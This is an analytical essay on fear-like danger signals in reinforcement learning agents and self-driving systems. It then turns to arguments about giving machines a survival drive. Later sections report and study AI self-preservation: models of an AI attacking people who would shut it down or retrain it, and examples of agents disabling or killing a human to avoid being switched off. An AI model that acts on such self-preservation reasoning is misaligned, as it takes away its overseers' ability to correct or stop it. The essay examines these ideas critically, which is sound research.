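3. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers, so safe experience never crowds out the dangerous kind.
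4. The agent subtracts the predicted danger when it updates its Q-values.

Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, a DQN normally adjusts its estimate for an action towards *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). This is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, *s*′. With intrinsic fear, the target becomes

*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ*F*(*s*′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1, the best next action is worth 10, λ is 5 and the fear model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, the target falls from 11 to 7.

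This might make an agent too timid, so Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it can lose. Suppose the best possible policy visits danger states with probability at most ε. Then the best policy under the fear penalty loses at most λε in average reward per step. This is because the penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λ in at most a share ε of its steps, or λε on average. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least that well, and removing its penalties can only raise its score. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

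The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate and that the agent finds the best policy. Someone must also be able to recognize catastrophes, at least afterwards. The theorem limits how much reward the agent can lose because of fear, but it doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40, so the theorem guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.5%, because the limit then allows the agent to lose all its reward. The player earns most near the top of the hill, close to the edge, so ε may not be small even in this game.

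The assumption about ε is much harder to satisfy in driving. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which a catastrophe could follow within a few steps. A car in motorway traffic is always a second or two from a possible crash, so with a fear radius of a few seconds, nearly every state would count as dangerous. The fear model would learn a narrower category, since it trains on states that did precede a crash. That category is more useful for driving, but the theorem uses the broader definition.

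A second theorem covers inaccurate fear models. The loss from their errors shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and rises with λ. But the proof multiplies the model's complexity, measured by its VC dimension, by 3,200 before dividing by the number of examples. If the VC dimension is only 100, the agent needs more than 320,000 examples before the limit on the error is meaningful. So the theorem is reassuring about the long run but gives little help in deciding when a particular fear model is good enough.

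The experiments were encouraging. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the results depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius, the agent survived for millions of steps in some runs and kept failing in others. In the failed runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. Replaying past catastrophes more often, without a danger zone, did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

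Lipton and colleagues labelled every lost life a catastrophe in three Atari games. The fearful agents scored more points in all three, with the largest gain in Freeway, where the ordinary agent never got its chicken across the road in the time allowed. In Seaquest, however, the fearful agent died about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been trading lives for points. A fear penalty allows this because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

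### From avoiding danger to handing over control

FNI-RL (fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning) applied a similar idea to driving. NTU (2024), the Singapore university whose engineers helped develop it, says the researchers programmed fear by making the car's decisions account for anticipated negative stimuli and uncertainty. According to *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), FNI-RL trains two agents against each other. One tries to earn reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and the other interferes in whatever way raises that fear most. NTU reports that the system beat human drivers at avoiding a vehicle that suddenly cut in. Over the full range of tests, it performed about as well as 30 certified drivers.

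*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with SAGE, a system in which fear can make the car defer, handing control to a human or another controller. An earlier paper on robot navigation, *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues), had already combined fear with curiosity.

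SAGE contains several neural networks that predict what will happen next if the car takes the action it intends. Each predicts the next state, the chance of a safety violation such as a collision, and how uncertain the prediction is. SAGE averages the results and computes fear as

*F* = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted chance of a violation, σ̂ is the uncertainty, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. SAGE can also run the prediction several steps ahead to catch dangers that take time to develop.

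The car defers when *F* exceeds a threshold τ, which depends on how unfamiliar the surroundings are. SAGE measures novelty, which Hu and colleagues call curiosity, by how far the next state differs from the one it predicted. It scales this difference to a number ρ and sets τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min), so higher novelty lowers the threshold and the car defers earlier.

For example, suppose the car is approaching a parked lorry that might hide a pedestrian. With β = 0.6, ĉ = 0.2 and σ̂ = 0.7, its fear is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. Suppose also that its threshold for handing over ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. If the car's recent predictions have been poor and ρ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.36, so the car hands over. On a familiar street where ρ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.54, so the car keeps driving with the same fear of 0.40.

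Most of the fear in this example, 0.28 out of 0.40, comes from ignorance. That is sensible, but the formula also lets confidence offset danger. If the networks are certain that there is a 50% chance of a crash, then ĉ = 0.5, σ̂ = 0 and fear is only 0.30, below both thresholds, so the car carries on. Better settings than these illustrative ones could avoid this case, but a designer who uses such a formula should probably add a separate limit on ĉ.

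Hu and colleagues treat σ̂ as a sign of gaps in the model's knowledge, but they compute it by averaging the spread that each network predicts. The usual sign of such gaps is disagreement between the networks. If each network were confident but their predictions were completely different, σ̂ would still be low. The novelty measure partly makes up for this, but SAGE can calculate it only after seeing what happened, so its first warning may come too late.

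After a handover, the expert controller stays in charge for a short period so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. The car records what the expert does and later imitates it, giving more weight to actions that it estimates were better than its own. Fear also shapes the car's policy directly, much as in Lipton and colleagues' method, except that λ rises when average fear is above a target and falls when it is below.

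### How much safer the fearful cars were

Hu and colleagues took 500 short traffic scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. They also made adversarial versions, in which other vehicles made dangerous moves such as cutting in suddenly. The table shows the results on the test scenes. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is a standard learning algorithm with no fear signal.

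| Method | Collisions, normal | Collisions, adversarial | Success, adversarial | Average speed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% | 7.94 m/s |

In adversarial traffic, SAGE had 70% fewer collisions than SAC and drove only about 5% slower, so the reduction did not come from driving very slowly. It still crashed in roughly one in eight adversarial scenes.

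However, only SAGE had expert help in training, from a separately trained driving policy that took over whenever fear crossed the threshold. This help was an even greater advantage in another experiment, where the car moved to an unfamiliar route two-thirds of the way through training. SAGE coped much better than the other agents, but its expert had already trained on the new route. Some of SAGE's success may therefore come from the expert's help. One way to test this would be to give another agent the same amount of help at random moments.

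Hu and colleagues tested each method on a real wheeled robot, with 20 trials in each of four indoor layouts. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials. HG-DAgger, which also learns from an expert's interventions, succeeded in 70, another human-guided method in 67, and SAC in 47. Expert help therefore seems to matter a lot, and SAGE did better than the other methods that use it. In one layout, another vehicle kept crossing the robot's path. The expert stopped abruptly, but after repeated fine-tuning the robot learned to go around behind the vehicle. The robot moved at about 0.4 metres per second, much slower than walking, so these trials provide little evidence about driving on a road.

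The Waymo results also seem to reflect how well the car drives on its own after training. Hu and colleagues say that the expert played no part in evaluation on the route task, and their post-training Waymo examples show the car driving without it. If the car was driving alone, the 13.2% figure is evidence that fear can identify useful moments for the expert to teach the car, but not that deferral prevents crashes once a car is in use. An expert policy can take control instantly, but a passenger has to look up and understand what is happening, and a warning a few steps ahead may not leave enough time. Deferral also requires a person or system more competent than the car.

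### Brain-SAD's emergency controller

Brain-SAD, which Rong and colleagues published in September 2026, uses fear to choose between two driving policies of its own instead of calling for outside help. One policy handles ordinary traffic and the other handles emergencies. Its fear signal is almost the same as SAGE's, a weighted sum of predicted collision risk and uncertainty over several imagined steps. High fear raises a "nervousness" signal, low fear raises a "calmness" signal, and the emergency policy takes over when nervousness is stronger.

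The emergency policy identifies nearby vehicles on a collision course and calculates how hard the car must brake for each. If the car is closing at speed *v* on a vehicle at distance *d*, with a minimum safe gap of *d*_min, the required deceleration is *v*² / [2(*d* − *d*_min)]. At 10 m/s, with a distance of 30 metres and a minimum gap of 5 metres, this is 2 m/s². The policy then allows only actions that brake at least as hard as the largest deceleration required for any of the vehicles.

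Rong and colleagues criticize FNI-RL for attaching fear to states rather than actions, so that two similar-looking scenes produce similar fear even if another driver is about to turn in only one of them. This objection has some merit but is easy to overstate, because an agent that fears a state can learn to avoid the actions that lead there, which is how intrinsic fear works. Evaluating each action directly should help mainly when the agent must react to something it hasn't had time to learn.

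Brain-SAD was tested in a traffic simulator at two single junctions (Scene B and the busier Scene C) and on a series of six junctions. The table shows the percentage of episodes completed without a collision.

| Test | FNI-RL | Brain-SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Scene B | 96.67% | 97.56% |
| Scene C | 93.48% | 97.11% |
| Six junctions in a row | 92.22% | 94.00% |

Brain-SAD was also faster, passing the six junctions in 100 seconds rather than 121. Its failure rate in Scene C was less than half of FNI-RL's, although another system, SafeAuto, reached 96.67% there, which is within the margin of error of Brain-SAD's result. Rong and colleagues reproduced the competing systems themselves, so the comparison depends partly on how well they tuned those systems. SAGE and Brain-SAD both beat FNI-RL, but in different simulators, so these results don't show which of the two is better.

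The researchers also removed parts of Brain-SAD to see which ones mattered. In Scene B, the ordinary-traffic policy alone succeeded 97.33% of the time, almost exactly as often as the full system, but took 29.8 seconds rather than 22.3. Switching between policies therefore saved time without making the car noticeably safer. The danger estimates inside each policy did affect the success rate. Removing the fear cost from the ordinary policy lowered its success rate to 93.56%. Removing the braking limit and the other bounds on the emergency policy's actions lowered its success rate from 93.33% to 82.00%.

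The fearful car wasn't especially cautious. In Scene C, its median time to collision, a measure of how soon it would hit another vehicle if nothing changed, was 1.10 seconds, slightly below FNI-RL's 1.14 and well below the 1.57 of the most careful system. Rong and colleagues call the driving "somewhat aggressive" and attribute it to the car's confidence after learning to handle collisions, which is what appraisal theory would predict when coping potential rises. This can be efficient in a simulator, but on a road where other drivers make unexpected mistakes, a smaller margin could be more dangerous than the success rates suggest.

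### Anxiety-like failures

A danger estimate can be too low or too high. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE may defer too late or unnecessarily if its sensors fail or the situation is very unusual. Other researchers have studied how miscalibrated fear affects an agent.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach an agent about fatal dangers without it dying first, as parents do when they warn children about a hot stove. The agent had to reach a goal in a simulated street scene where certain moves "killed" it, ending the episode. Dying carried no penalty, so ordinary learning gave the agent no reason to avoid it. The researchers gave the agent 38 short image sequences of someone approaching the danger and 38 of someone moving safely. A memory network compared the agent's latest steps with these examples and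 applied a penalty when they resembled the dangerous ones by more than a set threshold.

At a threshold of 0.25, even a weak resemblance triggered fear. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to generalized anxiety disorder, in which people come to associate danger with irrelevant features of a situation. The agent became extremely averse to risk. At 0.95, it explored more and died sooner. Episodes could last up to 150 steps, and the average was 129 at the low threshold, 108 at the high one, and 115 for an agent without fear.

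The results fit the comparison with anxiety imperfectly, because the longest episodes, at 135 steps, came from the middle threshold of 0.60. None of the agents came close to solving the task. Their average reward was at most 0.001, while a method that starts from a known good policy scored 0.769. The experiment shows that the threshold can change behaviour, but not that any threshold makes an agent both safe and useful.

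An older version of the method compared single images rather than sequences, and it penalized the agent constantly, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly. Its episodes lasted 61 steps on average, about half as long as those of the agent with no fear. A designer who adds fear to protect a machine could therefore make it reckless if the fear never switches off.

Excessive fear can also persist after its cause is gone. Prasad removed the penalty that had made agents avoid the goal beside the lava and continued training them, but they still chose that goal only 20% of the time. Prasad had used other changes to the reward to produce compulsive checking and reckless behaviour, and both disappeared as soon as those changes were removed. Avoidance persists because it prevents the agent from discovering that the danger has passed.

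For the same reason, rewarding the agents for taking the feared route didn't work, since they never went there to collect the reward. Prasad instead penalized the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. The agents then chose the risky goal 93% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary agents, so the treatment may have left them bolder than if they had never been anxious. A quarter of the original training time was enough to produce nearly the full anxiety effect in a healthy agent.

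This creates a problem for intrinsic fear. Its danger buffer never discards a state, which prevents the agent from repeating catastrophes, but the buffer also keeps harmless states that happened to come just before one. If the agent avoids those states, it will never collect the safe examples that could correct the mistake. SAGE may be less prone to this, because the expert can drive through the feared situation while the car records what happens. Deferral then works rather like supervised exposure. In Hu and colleagues' route experiment, fear and handovers both rose when the route changed and declined as the car learned.

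*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reviews a model of how fear can spread from a danger to places far from it. Ordinary Q-learning assumes the agent will later take the best available action. A pessimistic version values a state at (1 − *p*) times the value of the best action plus *p* times the value of the worst, where *p* is the degree of pessimism.

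Suppose a robot is standing at the top of a staircase. Stepping off has a value of −100, while stepping back has a value of 0 and leads to safety. An ordinary robot values its position at 0, since it can always step back. With *p* = 0.3, the position's value is −30. One step back, the worst action is to approach the stairs, so the value is 0.3 × −30 = −9, and two steps back it is −2.7. With *p* = 0.8, the three values are −80, −64 and −51, so the very pessimistic robot is still nearly two-thirds as afraid two steps back as it is at the top of the stairs.

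In this model, excessive fear comes from doubt about one's future ability to avoid harm. This doubt is much closer to what Lazarus meant by coping potential than Prasad's count of visible threats is. If a robot is afraid because it underestimates its own skill, the designer needs to correct its estimate of what it will do on the staircase, since better information about the staircase itself won't help much.

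### Does "fear" add anything?

The standard engineering framework for safe learning is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximizes reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost, such as collisions, below a budget. Hu and colleagues replace the cost with fear and require average fear to stay below a target, which leaves the same kind of mathematical problem. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* reaches a similar view from the study of people. It adds a fear-learning system to a model of human choice and lets uncertainty control how much influence fear has. This made exploration safer with little loss of efficiency, but the paper acknowledges that the fear system could in principle be viewed as a way of keeping constraint violations low.

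SAGE's fear signal differs from an ordinary collision penalty because it includes uncertainty as well as expected harm, and because it can trigger a request for help. Both features can be described without the word "fear". Engineers were already building uncertainty estimates, safety filters and methods for learning from human corrections. SAGE's useful contribution is to use one signal for several of these purposes.

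The Waymo test doesn't show whether SAGE is better than conventional constrained learning, because the only other system with a safety constraint was FNI-RL, which is also a fear system. SAC had no such constraint, so its poor results show only that predicting danger and learning from an expert help. To show whether "fear" is much more than a name, a test would need to compare SAGE with a conventional constrained agent that has the same predictions and expert.

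Mahajan and Seymour make a better case for borrowing from biology. They think engineers have done well at building safety into an agent's objective but have more to learn from animals about exploring safely. Animals are born wary of some dangers and can learn about others by watching. Sanchez and colleagues built an agent to learn by watching, and it performed poorly. This doesn't refute the idea, but it shows that a method inspired by biology can still fail.

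Intrinsic fear is better described as risk-sensitivity than as functional fear, since it changes only the values of actions. The term "functional fear" fits SAGE and Brain-SAD better, because a single evaluation affects both what the car learns and which controller is driving. But SAGE evaluates only the action the car has selected, so high fear may just mean that a safer action is available. To estimate coping potential, SAGE would have to compare the car's options and check whether any was good enough. Brain-SAD comes closer to this when it rates several candidate actions in ordinary traffic.

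The more important choice for safety is what the designer labels as dangerous, since that determines the object of fear.

| System | What it learns to fear | What fear does |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | Falling, dropping the pole, losing a life in a game | Lowers the value of actions that lead there |
| FNI-RL | Bad outcomes on the road, such as collisions | Limits the policy during training |
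| SAGE | Collisions, leaving the road, running red lights | Lowers the value of actions and hands over control |
| Brain-SAD | Collisions | Lowers the value of actions and triggers emergency braking |
| Sanchez and colleagues' agent | Steps that resemble an approach to "death" | Penalizes those steps |

The driving systems mainly treat contact as danger. In the Waymo test, the safety cost was 1 for any collision or for leaving the road, whatever the car hit. For the indoor robot, it rose from zero at one metre from an obstacle to its maximum at half a metre, whether the obstacle was a wall or a person. These safety costs don't separate harm to people from damage to the hardware. A designer who wants a car to risk a dented door to avoid hitting a child has to give the two outcomes different safety costs.

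Sanchez and colleagues warn that an unbalanced set of labeled examples could teach an agent to associate danger with a particular group of people. They also advise against using such methods in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead an agent to take unexpected risks.

Mahajan and Seymour distinguish safe exploration, which deals with external dangers, from self-preservation, which deals with internal ones such as a faulty component. They find that current methods rarely handle both. The driving systems deal almost entirely with external dangers, and none has a built-in survival drive. But a danger signal could come to cover shutdown without anyone intending it. In Lipton and colleagues' algorithm, any state that ends an episode incurs the full penalty λ, and being switched off could end an episode as a crash does.

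## Arguments for giving a machine a stake in its own survival, and the moral cost

A machine might learn to fear shutdown by accident, but some researchers want to give machines a stake in their own survival by design. Some of their arguments justify only a machine that avoids damage, such as a broken leg or a ruined battery, while others would justify a built-in survival drive. Switching off a robot on level ground shows the difference, because it ends the robot's operation without damaging anything.

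### Robots are expensive

Robots cost money, and their owners can't watch them all the time. Often only the robot can prevent a fall, so it seems sensible to make it look after itself. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made this idea his third law of robotics. In the version given in *The Future of Robots*, a robot "must protect its own existence" unless this conflicts with the higher laws, which forbid harming people and require obeying their orders.

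Asimov also imagined how this could go wrong. In his 1942 story "Runaround", the manufacturer has strengthened the third law in a robot called Speedy because the robot was so expensive. Two men on Mercury casually tell Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool with something dangerous near it. The danger grows as Speedy approaches, until self-protection exactly balances the order, and the robot circles the pool while the men run short of time. A real machine could get stuck in the same way if its designer gave self-protection a weight that could cancel out an order.

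The main objection is that the owner pays for a broken robot, so the robot should protect itself only as much as the owner would want. Suppose a $20,000 robot has a 10% chance of wrecking itself on an icy path. The expected loss is $2,000, which is too much for delivering a $50 parcel but not for delivering medicine that someone urgently needs. Bomb-disposal robots are useful because their owners would rather lose a robot than a person.

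This argument therefore supports making a robot avoid damage, but only within limits. It gives no reason to make a robot fear its off switch, since switching it off often protects the hardware. Asimov's wording goes further than the argument, because "existence" can cover more than hardware. The argument hardly applies to a language model, since ending one running copy breaks nothing and leaves the other copies intact.

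### Robots that let people kick them

Robertson (2021) argues in *Artificial Emotions for Rapid Online Explorative Learning* that robots need something like the brain's fear circuit because of how people will treat them. A Boston Dynamics robot can stay upright when someone kicks it, but it doesn't remember the kick a minute later or learn to avoid the next one, while the person learns to kick more effectively. A rat, in contrast, learns to avoid what hurts it and fights back if cornered. Robertson predicts that people will abuse robots once they discover that the robots do nothing to protect themselves, and that schoolchildren will enjoy harassing a friendly delivery robot.

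Robertson's design, called CARL, treats emergencies such as free fall or an overextended joint as "pain". The robot then searches its memory of the last few moments for the cause, favouring things that were nearby, alive, making frightening noises or already known to be dangerous. It uses images from just before the injury to train a recognizer, so that the next sight of the cause seizes its attention and triggers a response. The same circuit could protect people. Robertson points out that a robot could learn by trial and error not to let a grandmother fall down the stairs, but only after several grandmothers had died.

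The argument about abuse assumes that a robot's fear would deter bullies, which may not be true. A robot that leaves is harder to kick, but children may find it more fun to chase. A robot that fought back when cornered would be worse than one that people bully. Only trials with real people could settle this, and CARL's first job, watching someone carry out a repair and offering advice, provides little evidence about how bullies would react. A camera that reported attacks to the owner might work just as well.

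CARL could also learn to fear the wrong people. Robertson accepts some false alarms, reasoning that an irrational fear is generally better than missing something deadly. That makes sense for an animal, but if a technician bends a robot's joint too far during a repair, the robot registers pain while the technician is alive and close by. It may then learn to fear the person whose job includes switching it off. Robertson proposes using higher-level reasoning to overrule the first guess, as when someone shot by a distant sniper realizes that the dog beside them isn't to blame. But Robertson leaves the details of that reasoning to a later article, and the robot would need it as soon as it started work.

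Even if fear does deter bullies, this is an argument for avoiding damage, not for dreading shutdown. CARL doesn't need that dread. It can steady itself and shut down safely when its battery is too low to reach a charger, and it lies dormant when nothing seems worth doing.

### Vulnerable bodies and concern for others

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, make a case for valuing continuation itself. They think that research on intelligent machines has neglected the question of whose goals the machines pursue, and that in an unpredictable world a machine should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation. Living things pursue this goal through homeostasis, and feelings are how a mind registers the state of life in its body. Man and Damasio propose machines that work in a similar way, drawing on soft robotics, which uses flexible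 materials instead of rigid ones. Their argument, with the claim about other people that its supporters often attach to it, runs as follows:

1. A machine that must keep its own body within safe limits has something at stake.
2. This stake motivates the machine and gives it a way to evaluate its own behaviour.
3. If the machine can also sense how others are doing, it will come to care about them.

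Li and colleagues report a cautious version of the third step, that machines that sense both their own states and people's emotions would not inevitably threaten humanity.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), with Damasio as a coauthor, develop that step in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They define a terminal state as one that an agent can't leave, and empowerment, roughly, as how much influence the agent has over its future. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state, so an agent that tries to maximize it over the long run will try to stay alive. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, which gives it a reason to keep helpful ones alive and able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that the agent may begin to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

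A later experiment by Naoto Yoshida and Man is a counterexample to the simplest form of this argument. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) simulates two agents that need food, only one of which can reach it. At each step, that agent either eats or passes food to its partner. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row. The agent with the food earns reward by reducing its drive *D*, which measures how far it is from its preferred state. *D* is about 0.05 when the agent is well fed and 3.0 when it is hungry.

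Agents that regulated only their own energy rarely shared. Letting the agent see that its partner was hungry made no difference. Sharing appeared only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's hunger to the agent's own drive:

*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

When an agent's drive is coupled to its partner's hunger, a hungry partner adds about 1.5 to that drive, so the agent earns a reward by passing food. Agents with this coupling kept both partners alive for long periods. If they could also see the partner's state, they passed food more often when the partner needed it.

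The agents were vulnerable and could know that another was in need, but they didn't help unless the researchers wrote a term for concern into the formula. The number in that term set how much they cared. At 0.5, an agent as hungry as its partner gains more by feeding itself, while a number above 1 would put the partner first. A designer might therefore get the same concern by leaving out *D*(self), but Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent that cared only about its partner.

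Vulnerability did help the agent understand its partner. In a further experiment, the agent had to work out its partner's energy from outward expressions, and it learned to do so from how its own expressions varied with its own energy. In one version, pairs survived for an average of 2,812 steps when the agent had learned to read expressions this way and 1,182 when it had not. But understanding alone wasn't enough to make the agent care about its partner. When it could read its partner without sharing its hunger, pairs lasted only about 350 steps.

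Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that their theory is about agents that depend on each other and look far ahead. Yoshida and Man did test one world in which either agent could have an accident and need its partner to rescue it, and uncoupled agents didn't learn to help there either. But those agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 300 steps away counted for only 5% of its value, while each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps. The experiment shows that a vulnerable body is not enough to make an agent care about another, but a fair test of the longer-term theory would need agents that give more weight to distant rewards.

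Even if patient agents did learn to help, their help would depend on people being useful to them. A machine that could repair and power itself would have less reason to look after anyone. Permanent shutdown also looks like a terminal state, so a machine that cares about its future options would try to avoid it. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that such machines will be wary of anything irreversible, and so cautious about drastic actions, but they would also be wary of their own deletion. The researchers acknowledge that these machines might resist shutdown, but argue that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. Yoshida and Man's results give some reason to doubt that shared vulnerability produces shared priorities.

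### Something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein treat the problem as one of deterrence. They assume that an AI has goals that conflict with ours and is powerful enough that it might win a fight with us. People will want to shut it down or retrain it, and it will want to stop them. The table shows the payoffs in their model, where an "attack" by people includes shutdown and retraining.

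| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a payoff of 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing left to lose.

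A legal right not to be shut down could solve this only for some payoffs. In the model, people may still exploit the AI, but the law makes them treat it better, which moves 1,500 from their payoff to the AI's. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI rebelling, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better by leaving it alone, and the AI would attack. The AI also has little reason to trust a promise that requires people to give up so much, especially if they expect it to become stronger and would rather act while they have the advantage.

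Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Trade can benefit both sides repeatedly, and an AI that attacked people would lose all its future gains. Courts could also seize an AI's assets, so penalties could fit the offence. They admit that this would fail with an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from people. Since a rich AI might use its wealth to become that powerful, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and deny them rights to copy themselves or keep their activities private.

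The prospect of losing resources and trade deters the AI in the model, which has only instrumental self-preservation, so none of this requires a survival drive. A small extension of the model shows that adding one would have mixed effects. Suppose the AI also values its own survival at 10,000, and has a 70% chance of surviving if it attacks peaceful people and a 50% chance if both sides attack.

- If it trusts people to leave it alone, attacking is worth 5,000 + 7,000 = 12,000 and peace is worth 3,000 + 10,000 = 13,000, so it keeps the peace.
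- If it expects people to shut it down, fighting is worth 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 and giving in is worth nothing. Without the survival drive, fighting would be worth only 1,000.

On these numbers, a survival drive deters an AI that trusts people not to switch it off, but makes an AI that expects shutdown fight much harder. For deterrence to work, people would have to give up the main safeguard they would want to keep, the option of shutting the machine down. The argument also applies only to AIs whose goals already conflict with ours. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might be wise to forbid building such AIs, if that were feasible. Their proposal is a way to coexist with such AIs, and doesn't justify giving a stake to a machine that would otherwise have none.

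### Could shutdown harm a machine?

A survival drive might harm the machine as well as people. Salib and Goldstein describe several views of what makes a being matter morally. Some philosophers think conscious experience of any kind is enough, while others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain. On either view, functional fear matters morally only if the machine feels something. A third view is that having desires or goals is enough. If so, shutting down a machine with a survival drive could harm it even if it felt nothing, because shutdown would frustrate what it wants. Defenders of this view need a demanding definition of desire, however, because under a loose one even a thermostat might matter morally.

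Suffering and frustrated desires are different harms that call for different precautions. If a technician pauses a robot overnight and restarts it with its memory intact, the robot has lost little of what it wanted. But if it actually feels fear, it may suffer whenever it expects to be switched off, even if that never happens.

*Artificial consciousness* reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on some research until 2050 because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. In his view, a being suffers if it is conscious, has a model of itself, is in a state it experiences as bad, and can't recognize that state as merely a representation. Nobody knows how to test a machine for all four conditions. Software is also easy to copy, so one mistake could create a vast number of suffering machines.

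A survival drive brings a machine closer to meeting Metzinger's conditions, since it requires at least a basic model of the self and a state that the machine tries to escape. Some methods of giving machines empathy would bring them closer still. The roboticist Minoru Asada designed a robot with a model of the nervous system's response to pain, so that it could simulate pain and "catch" the emotions of others. If the simulated pain became real, people would have created pain to make a machine empathetic. According to *Artificial consciousness*, Metzinger and others have discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, in states that resemble Buddhist meditation. A survival drive works against this approach because it strengthens the attachment to the self that Buddhist practice aims to loosen.

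If Hinton is right that frightened robots would really be afraid, these are practical questions for anyone who builds one. But his claim doesn't establish that the fear would be unpleasant, since he defines feelings by the actions they would prompt.

Other researchers think feeling depends on a living body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a computer that simulates fear feels nothing. Damasio also ties feeling to the body. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) quotes his description of feelings as "the expression of human flourishing or human distress" in both mind and body, and notes that we don't readily attribute feelings to a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery.

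This is reassuring about language models, which have no bodies to keep alive, but less so about the machines that Man and Damasio propose. They want to give machines much of what Damasio thinks ordinary computers lack. The closer a machine comes to having a living body, the weaker this reason for dismissing its suffering becomes, though Seth could still say that regulating a battery is nothing like being alive. Man and Damasio hedge on whether their machines would really feel. In a passage quoted by Nerdist, they write that homeostatic robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling" even if they never had full inner experience.

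### Do safety and welfare conflict?

In 2025, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension. To keep people safe, researchers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter them and shut them down. Doing these things to people would raise serious ethical questions. Adrià Moret argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm AI systems in the near future, and also finds a partial tension between AI welfare and safety.

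*Understand, align, cooperate* is more optimistic. It accepts that the tensions are real but warns that dwelling on them could make people overlook measures that protect both humans and AIs. For example, a method for seeing what happens inside a model might reveal both a plan to escape and signs of distress. Long, Sebo and Sims also want researchers to look for such measures, so the disagreement is mostly about how much conflict will remain.

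A survival drive would add to that conflict. A machine that wants what its overseers want is less dangerous, and it is better off because it is less often frustrated. But a machine that wants to stay on can't always want what its overseers want, because sometimes they will need to switch it off. Designers can avoid this particular conflict by leaving the drive out.

One objection to building machines with no stake in their own survival is that it resembles breeding servants who don't mind dying. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a person, its designers should give it an appropriate sense of its own value. This is a good reason not to build such an AI for a job in which people may have to shut it down, but a much weaker reason to add a fear of death to a delivery robot, which probably has no interest in survival until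 somebody gives it one.

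## Self-preservation and corrigibility

A delivery robot can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown because of its task, a flaw in its training, or a drive that a designer added on purpose. The first two can arise even if nobody gives the robot an interest in survival. People often confuse these three kinds of reasons, but they last for different lengths of time and need different remedies.

### Where self-preservation comes from

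A delivery robot that avoids being switched off because it still has a parcel to deliver shows instrumental self-preservation. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. The robot can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to keep people from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, its best plan may be to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro thinks the same reasoning would lead the robot to prevent physical damage and to resist changes to its goal, since it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to play checkers as well.

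In a 2019 exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy problem in which an agent earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Although the agent has "no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct", the optimal plan includes pressing the button, because the agent can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

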